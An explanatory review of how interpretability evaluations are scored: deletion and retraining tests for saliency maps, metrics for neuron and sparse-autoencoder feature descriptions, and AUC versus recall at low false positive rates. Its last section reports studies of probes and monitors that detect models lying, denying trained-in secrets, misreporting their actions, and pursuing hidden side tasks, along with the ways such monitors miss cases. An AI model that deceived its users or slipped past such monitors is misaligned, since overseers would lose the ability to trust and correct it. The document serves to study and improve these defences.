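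Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking. When the most relevant pixels went first, gradient × input came top if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP came top if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant went first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low importance to large patches of even colour, and painting over those removes little that any classifier needs. They also point out that gradient × input and SHAP give some pixels negative values, so the least-relevant-first order begins with pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class. Both methods did worse than a random order overall, but better on the 1,600 images that the network classified with confidence of 0.8 or less.

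Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. They also call the analogy with human raters "imperfect". Raters usually judge the same performance, while each image is a new case. An explanation method might work better on some images than others, so a low alpha could partly reflect the methods rather than the metric. But that would not explain why an edge detector can score near the top. Because an edge detector uses no information about the network, its high score shows that the metric does not measure faithfulness alone.

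The borrowed reliability statistics exposed a fault in the deletion scores, but higher agreement would not establish that a score is valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same checks to a different kind of score. The researchers arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two showing the target class, and scored maps by whether the importance fell on those two. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. Yet the researchers point out that a map that marked a single pixel could get a perfect score.

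### Missing evidence or a damaged picture?

A photograph with grey holes in it is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the network's training data. The network's output may change because the holes removed evidence or because the network didn't train on pictures with holes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this second cause matters. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on similarly damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

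Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher computes a saliency map for every training and test picture, replaces the pixels marked as most important with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the explanation method scores. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, which they deliberately ranked in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

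On real photographs, three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

The main objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour needs explaining. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions about the retrained network may not hold for the original. Suppose the original network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, which a safety auditor would want to know about. A correct map highlights the watermark, but once the watermark is deleted, the retrained network can learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map gets a poor score.

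Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. A bird-shaped hole may reveal that the picture showed a bird, a problem that *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as a spurious link between the mask and the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, a variant that fills each gap with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels so that the altered pixels are harder to identify. ROAD's results with and without retraining were similar enough that the researchers dropped the retraining. The fill relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it does not suit text.

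Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem with both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a finished saliency map cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. The shape of the mask probably explains this. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random 90% of pixels left a retrained network with 62% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5%, even though neither mask contains any information about the network. A method that produces smooth, compact maps therefore has an advantage on these tests whether or not its maps are faithful.

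### Deletion tests on language models

Researchers now use deletion tests to judge explanations of language models. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences from the input and cites its method's wins in all 40 comparisons on one set of tasks as evidence that the method better captures the model's causal reasoning. Recent work gives reasons to be more cautious about drawing that conclusion from deletion tests.

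In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven fairly small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that an explanation ranked highest, altered the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation outperforms, so unlike a raw AOPC, it has a clear chance level of 50%.

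They altered the text in two ways, by deleting the other tokens or by replacing them with tokens from other texts. For explanations based on attention weights, some of the win rates were:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

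In five of 28 comparisons, the choice between deletion and replacement moved the result across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty describe replacement as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but their own example turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not natural English either. Replacement is better seen as a second way of damaging the text. An explanation that does well under both methods has stronger support than one that passes a single test.

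Comparison with random sets also revealed failures that raw scores can hide, because removing almost anything harms the output. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%, although six of those were within three percentage points of that threshold. In a test on steps of written reasoning, removing the steps marked as important for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task produced a seemingly high score of 0.86, but the marked steps beat only 20% of random selections.

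Other repairs alter the model or soften the deletion. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method from Xu Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to handle altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this no longer tests the model as people use it, which is similar to the objection to ROAR. Soft deletion keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) showed that the result then depends on the size of the scores as well as the quality of the explanation. If one method gives ten words an average score of 0.8 and another gives them 0.2, the test keeps about eight words for the first method and two for the second. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. After rescaling, no method consistently did best on Llama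 and Mistral models when the test measured whether the kept words preserve the output.

### What the explanation is supposed to mean

Some disagreements between tests would remain even if researchers could remove words or pixels without side effects. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what makes a feature important. An important feature may be one that the output depends on, which is what deletion measures, or one that is enough to produce the output, which is what insertion measures. This difference may explain part of the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found, because a test that removes the least relevant pixels first checks whether the remaining pixels are enough.

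Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting those reasons. A simpler model might refuse anyone with an unpaid debt or a recent bankruptcy. If an applicant has both, removing only one doesn't change the refusal, so a test that deletes one fact at a time would suggest that neither was a reason, even though either is enough for a refusal.

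## Which scores from information retrieval can tell a right neuron description from a wrong one?

Interpretability researchers describe what one component of a network responds to in general, for example "pets". A useful score should fall when the description is too broad or too narrow. Recall does not fall when the description is too broad, and precision does not fall when it is too narrow. AUC hardly changes in one of these cases if the component rarely responds. Correlation, F1 and a few other scores fall in both cases if researchers calculate them on a fair sample of inputs.

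### From top examples to a description

A neuron in an artificial neural network computes one number, its activation, for each input, and it fires when this number is high. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer from a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any given input. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

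Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a single model routinely have between 100,000 and 10 million features, far too many for people to inspect. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, show them to a language model and ask for a short phrase that fits them all. Other methods search a fixed list of labelled concepts for the best match. With either approach, somebody then has to check the phrase against inputs that weren't used to produce it.

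That check resembles a search problem. The description is the query, the inputs are the documents, and a correct query returns every input on which the unit fires and no others. If A is the set of inputs on which the unit fires and C is the set that the description fits, the standard retrieval scores are:

Recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

Precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

F1 = 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|)

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

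Intersection over union (IoU) always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Pearson's correlation between the activations and the concept labels is an alternative that needs no cut-off for when a neuron counts as firing.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a small example. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron fires on the first three. Four candidate descriptions score as follows:

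| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet". F1 and IoU are perfect only for "pet", the right answer. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because that label applies to every picture and so never varies.

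Real descriptions go wrong in the same way as "animal". *SAEExplainer*, a 2026 paper on a method for writing descriptions, discusses a feature that an existing description linked to third-person singular verbs, and reports that the actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. A person shown only the feature's strongest examples could reasonably agree that each contains such a verb, but sample texts written from that description did not activate the feature.

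People who rate descriptions often see only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this kind of crowdsourced study measures only recall, since it never includes an input that fits the description but does not activate the unit. Recall and precision swap if the concept is treated as the truth and the unit as the predictor. The same three researchers use the opposite names in Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, so anyone comparing papers has to check the formulas.

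### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues put the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one mathematical framework and tested whether 18 metrics react to both kinds of error. Their Missing Labels test deletes each positive label of a unit's correct concept with a probability of one half, to imitate a description that is too narrow. Their Extra Labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change.

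The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001. They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that match a concept exactly, with firing rates ranging from half of all inputs to 1 in 10,000. A metric passed if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in both tests, on both real and simulated units.

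A separate experiment used units with a known function, mostly neurons in a network's final layer, where training assigns each neuron to a class. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones. They summarised this with AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, on which random guessing would score close to 0 because almost all the pairings are wrong. The table shows the results for the real units:

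| Metric | Score drops when labels are missing | Score drops when labels are added | Known-function experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC (unit as truth) | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC (concept as truth) | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
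| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only the first five metrics passed. Cosine similarity, one of the five, is correlation without first subtracting the averages. Two others were borderline. When labels were missing, precision fell in about half of the cases, because randomly deleting labels leaves it unchanged on average and a small drop is about as likely as a small rise. Spearman's rank correlation did worst in the known-function experiment, at 0.09. Its value depends mostly on how it ranks the many inputs on which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

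The known-function experiment is stronger evidence for correlation than for the label tests' split between passing and failing scores. Precision failed the label tests but scored 0.80 in this experiment, almost the same as F1 and IoU, which passed. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that scores that first convert activations to "firing" or "not firing" lose useful information, and that no single cut-off suits every unit.

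Real mistakes may not be random, since people are unlikely to describe a neuron as responding to pets plus an arbitrary handful of other pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same five metrics stayed above 90%, and no metric that had clearly failed now passed. Some results changed considerably, though. AUC dropped for 52% of neurons when the researchers replaced a class with its parent category, compared with 17% when they added random labels.

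### Why AUC hardly changes

A short calculation shows why AUC fails. Suppose a unit fires on a share *p* of inputs, and a description labels exactly those inputs. If we double the number of labels, all the extra ones fall on inputs where the unit is silent, so a share *p*/(1 − *p*) of those inputs is now wrongly labeled.

AUC here compares inputs on which the unit fires with silent ones, in pairs. Every firing input has the label, so a pair earns a full point if the silent input has no label, and half a point if it has one:

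AUC = (1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)) + ½ × *p*/(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*/(2(1 − *p*))

The description now fits twice as many inputs as it should, so IoU is *p*/2*p*, or 0.5, however rare the unit's firing is. AUC approaches 1 as firing becomes rarer:

| Share of inputs on which the unit fires | AUC | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.944 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9949 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

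In the last row, half of the inputs that the description picks out are wrong, but AUC has fallen by only 0.0005. Even a description that fits ten times as many inputs as it should, with a precision of 10%, would have an AUC of 0.995. AUC stays high because it depends on the fraction of silent inputs that the description wrongly matches. That fraction is tiny even when there are as many false matches as inputs on which the unit fires, or more. Detectors of rare misbehaviour have the same problem, and it is especially serious for SAE features because their designers train them to fire rarely.

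If the concept is treated as the truth and the activation as the score, AUC has the opposite weakness and barely penalises a description that is too narrow. Removing half of the positive labels from a perfect description lowers the AUC from 1 to 1 − *p*/(2(2 − *p*)), which is 0.99975 for a unit that fires on 1 input in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001).

AUC is also harder to estimate for rare concepts. Yan and colleagues derived limits on how far a score from a finite sample is likely to be from its true value. For a set of 50,000 pictures, 50 of which show the concept, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured AUC is within about 0.19 of its true value, compared with about 0.006 for accuracy. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller. Accuracy is easier to estimate but still uninformative, since it fails both label tests.

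AUC is still in use. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, assigns each neuron the concept with the highest AUC. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores labels for neurons in vision models using AUC, average activation and a correlation. Both papers compute AUC with the concept as the ground truth, so a label that is too narrow can still score well.

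### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes both label tests on a representative sample but fails on a top-and-random sample, which combines a unit's strongest inputs with inputs chosen at random. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used top-and-random samples in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by simulation, in which a language model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

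This sampling saves compute. A unit that fires on 1 input in 1,000 would probably not fire at all in a small random sample, leaving nothing to predict. But a small sample is also likely to miss false matches when they are this rare. Suppose a description fits every input on which the unit fires and an equal number on which it doesn't, and the sample has 25 inputs on which the unit fires and 25 random ones. Each silent input has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by mistake, so about 97.5% of such samples would contain no false match, and the description would get a perfect correlation. The score is then close to recall, because almost all its information comes from inputs on which the unit fires.

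Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding by Jing Huang and colleagues that some of OpenAI's descriptions with very high correlations had low F1 scores. In the known-function experiment, top-and-random sampling reduced the score for correlation from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below the score for recall.

Information retrieval uses a similar shortcut, called pooling, because large collections contain too many documents for people to judge. Organisers of shared evaluations often pool the top results from every competing search system, have people judge the pool, and treat everything outside it as irrelevant when they compute precision, recall or ranking scores such as nDCG. Relevant documents that no system found are therefore left out of the count, which makes recall look better than it is. People can still catch false matches near the top of each system's results, because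 those results are in the pool.

Top-and-random sampling has the opposite problem. It selects inputs by how strongly the unit fires, which is like building the pool from documents already known to be relevant, so it leaves out most of the inputs that the description would wrongly return. A closer equivalent of pooling would also collect inputs that fit the description and check whether the unit fires on them.

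A top-and-random score can also reward a model for telling the two halves of the sample apart. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. A predictor that gave every token in a text that text's true average activation had a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions from the descriptions. The simple predictor uses the true activations, so nobody could use it to score descriptions, but it shows how high the correlation can be without distinguishing between tokens in the same text. Some of that credit is legitimate, since a good description should help a model recognise the right kind of text. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within texts separately.

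The standard correction for a skewed sample is to give less weight to the inputs that the sampling favours. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied it to human ratings in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They used an image model that takes little compute to guess which pictures would contribute most to the correlation, and sampled those pictures more often. To correct for this, they multiplied each picture's contribution by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under their scheme, so the result still estimates the correlation over the full dataset. Their method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

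Raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among crowdworkers. If a concept appears in one picture in 1,000, a single rater with that error rate would mark about 130 pictures by mistake for every correct one. They used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings of each picture with a prior probability that the concept is present, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720, which weakens the main practical argument for measuring recall alone.

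### The case for AUC

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT, which searches for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that gives a neuron the highest AUC when the concept is treated as the truth. They chose AUC over IoU, the score used in an earlier method, Network Dissection, partly because IoU had given some neurons implausible labels.

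The main example is a neuron in a network trained to recognise scenes. Choosing its label by IoU gave "car", while choosing by AUC gave "ocean". The IoU for "ocean" was zero, even though ocean pictures were among those that activated the neuron most. On this evidence "ocean" is the better label, but a researcher relying on IoU would have discarded it.

However, the two scores measured different things. Network Dissection's IoU is the overlap between the pixels where a neuron is most active and the pixels marked as showing the concept. INVERT averages the neuron's activity over each picture and compares the averages across pictures. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on pixel overlap, but it doesn't show how an IoU based on whole pictures would have done.

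Bykov and colleagues also tested INVERT on output neurons with known classes. On three image classifiers, it correctly identified 73% to 87% of the classes, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. Part of the gap may come from the pixel masks, which the researchers had to approximate with rectangular boxes. But AUC also did well in one of Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments, on neurons trained to detect attributes of birds. With the concept as the ground truth, it scored 0.90, about the same as correlation (0.89) and far above IoU (0.64). A metric can choose well among clearly different labels and still be poor at separating a label from a slightly narrower one.

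Another advantage of AUC is its significance test, which comes from the link to the Wilcoxon statistic that Hanley and McNeil had used in radiology. Bykov and colleagues report a p-value of 0.35 for a poor description of one neuron, and values below 0.005 for all of INVERT's descriptions of the same neuron. The test can rule out a chance match, but a description that is much too narrow can also be highly significant, so the test cannot show that a description has the right breadth.

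Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their AUC favours narrow concepts, and let the user set a minimum share of pictures that a description must fit. For one neuron, the best three-part description was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96, but it fitted only 0.3% of the pictures. When the researchers required at least 1%, the best description covered a broad group of motor vehicles and its AUC was 0.82. The user has to choose this minimum without knowing how broad the neuron's true concept is.

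No choice of metric can identify the right description if it is missing from the list of concepts being searched. INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon" when its list of concepts had no entry for watermarks. After the researchers added pictures with artificial watermarks to the dataset, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

### What passing the label tests leaves open

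Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary conditions, so a metric that passes may still have other faults, as cosine similarity does. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, cosine similarity's score in the known-function experiment fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05, and no other metric's score changed. The added constant makes no functional difference, because the next layer of the network can cancel it out. Correlation is safer than cosine similarity because it subtracts the average first, which removes the constant.

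The results for neurons with known functions also come mostly from the final layer, where training ties neurons to human categories. Neurons in earlier layers may have no short description, and the ranking of metrics might differ for them.

Finally, the tests cover only descriptions of what makes a unit fire. A unit also affects what the network does next, and a description can be right about one and wrong about the other. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore scores three descriptions of each SAE feature: one of the inputs that activate it, one of how the output changes when researchers alter it, and one of how the two are related.

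The input score in that paper is also a practical way to test for both kinds of error. A language model writes some prompts that fit the description and others that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean (the average used in F1) of the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that do not. If a pets neuron were described as "animal", many matching prompts would fail to activate it, and if it were described as "dog", near misses about cats would activate it. Because the researchers choose how many prompts of each kind to use, rare firing does not distort the score. The method could still miss that a feature also fires on something unrelated, since neither set of prompts would include it.

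Text that resembles a feature's strongest examples does not always activate the feature, even when no written description is involved. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write such texts. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate on them, although human raters confirmed that the texts were similar to the examples. The average activation rate fell as SAEs became larger.

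### Scoring SAE features at scale

Most work on SAEs relies on language models to both write and score descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies simulation and detection as the two dominant approaches. In detection, a model reads a description and decides whether the feature fires on a given text. A variant called fuzzing marks some of the tokens, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

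van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined the reliability of these scores. Their detection score is an AUC over top-activating and random texts, so it combines the two choices that failed the Extra Labels test. They varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on every metric and for both language models in the study.

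The intraclass correlation measures reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw of examples changed, the correlation for detection scores was 0.18 on one language model and 0.07 on the other, and for simulation scores it was slightly below zero on both. The average score over all features stayed fairly stable, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. So a researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features for further study may be choosing them largely by chance. Rewording the descriptions mattered much less, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and simulation.

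Chen found a different problem in fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in texts where the feature fired and 3.6 in texts where it did not. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time on average across the two kinds of text, while the language models that had read the description and the text were right 83.8% of the time. The rule relied on information about how many marks there were in texts where the feature did not fire, but a version without that information still reached 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

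The language models may not have been counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of one of the original models, run again on the new items, hardly changed. The experiments show that a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for a description unless researchers also report the score of a rule that ignores the description. They do not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Shuffling the descriptions is another useful control. On newly cut texts, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the real descriptions and 0.013 from shuffled ones.

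A description can also be accurate without identifying a particular feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed labels experts had written for 722 features in two language models. Only 235 of the labels were distinct, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns". McCann proves that if two features fire on the same texts and have the same description, their detection scores must be equal, so the score cannot show whether the description distinguishes them.

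The same is true of correlation, F1 and every other score based only on a description and one feature's activations. But some of the 101 features do fire in different contexts. According to the experts' notes, one responds in algebra and another in scientific writing. For those features, "plural nouns" is too broad, and precision on a representative sample would show this. McCann proposes a more direct test, in which a model uses the description to tell texts that activate only the feature from texts that activate only a similar one. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, however accurately it predicts when either fires.

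## What does a high AUC say about a detector of rare misbehaviour?

A high AUC means that a detector usually gives bad cases higher scores than harmless ones. It doesn't measure how many bad cases the detector catches at the threshold its operator uses, or how many false alarms it raises there. When misbehaviour is rare, those false alarms can make the detector unusable. Recall at a low false positive rate is more informative, but its meaning depends on which harmless cases the researchers tested and who labelled them.

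### From activations to an alarm

Companies that run language models want to know when a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, or when a model is deceiving its user. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but that is expensive. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes for cyberattack requests did about as well as prompted language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

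A probe often scores every token, so researchers combine these scores into one score per response, for example by taking the mean or the maximum. They then choose a threshold above which the detector flags the response.

AUC leaves out the choice of threshold, which suited its earlier uses. A researcher comparing two ways of reading scans wants a result that doesn't depend on how cautious one reader is, or on how many patients in the sample were ill. Hospitals can choose their thresholds later. But the operator of a working detector has already chosen a threshold, and AUC mostly describes performance at other thresholds.

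The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector that caught no misbehaviour at false positive rates below 1% and all of it at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

Suppose Detector A catches 90% of bad cases with no false alarms, and its recall then rises in a straight line to 100% at a false positive rate of 1. Detector B's recall rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 0.1, and stays there. Their areas are equal:

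AUC of A = 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.95

AUC of B = ½ × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.95

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 90% of the bad cases and B catches 1%. B overtakes A only when the false positive rate exceeds about 9%. A scores 90% of bad cases above every harmless case but does not separate the other 10% from harmless cases. B gives every bad case a high score but does not separate bad cases from the highest-scoring 10% of harmless ones.

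### What a 1% false positive rate costs

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are bad, and a detector has 95% recall at a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%. Reviewers have to read about 106 flagged conversations for every bad one they find.

In general, if π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate:

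Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half of the alarms to be real at this base rate and recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless conversations. On a test set in which half of the cases are bad, the original detector would have the same AUC as it does at this base rate, but its precision would be 99%.

If staff have time to read only the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations in the million, they will see about 90 of the 100 bad ones with A and about one with B.

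### Recall and AUC in deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported recall at a 1% false positive rate as well as AUC. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and described its scoring in detail. In their version, the training data pairs factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two conditions using the model's activations. A response's score is the average over its tokens. The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

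Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across answers, instead of each answer's average score. After they corrected it, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, flagging more than 1% of the everyday answers. This kind of error does not affect AUC, because correcting it moves the threshold without changing how the responses are ranked.

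Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on two kinds of lying. In the first, a prompt led the model to give false answers to trivia questions. In the second, training had given the model a secret, such as a belief that the user is female, and taught it to deny this when asked. They compared the probe with two detectors that use follow-up questions. One, called Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations as it answers whether it lied. The other looks at how the model answers 50 unrelated questions. The table includes balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest responses that the detector correctly leaves alone, for which chance is 0.5:

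| Detector | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On trained lies, both probes have an AUC of 0.75, but at the thresholds set on everyday chat, the first is close to guessing and the second is somewhat better. The first probe's ranking still contains some information about lying, but classifying at its threshold uses almost none of it.

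A newer result resembles the invented Detector B. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as usage limits or conflicting orders, and compared the agents' reports with what they had done. A probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained false claims. Recall rose to 56.8% at a false positive rate of 2% and 100% at 5%. Only 37 runs contained false claims, so 18.9% is 7 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%. Even 34% is far below what most readers would expect from an AUC of 0.979.

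A small difference in AUC can also accompany a large difference in how much misbehaviour two detectors catch at a low false positive rate. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task the user had not asked for. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions. But on the largest Qwen model in the study, at a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than the language model Kimi K3 did. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall, so the 1% rate might not hold on new data. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

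### Which harmless cases?

A detector's false positive rate depends on which harmless cases are in the test. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. An evaluator could report either the first or the last figure as "the false positive rate", although the last is about 16 times the first.

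Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. This weighting implies a judgement about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weighting would be right only if a missed attack were about 1,000 times as bad. An operator who disagreed could change the weighting, which isn't possible with AUC.

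A weighted error is still a single number, so it can hide a serious failure. Another probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, yet its weighted error was only 3.5%. The probe they selected missed 3% of those attacks and had a weighted error of 2.6%.

Researchers also count errors in different units. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces. A trace is the record of a whole interaction, and a chunk is one request, action or explanation within it. At that rate, a million harmless traces would produce up to 50,000 false alarms. The rate on everyday traffic may well be lower, because the researchers deliberately used difficult harmless traces.

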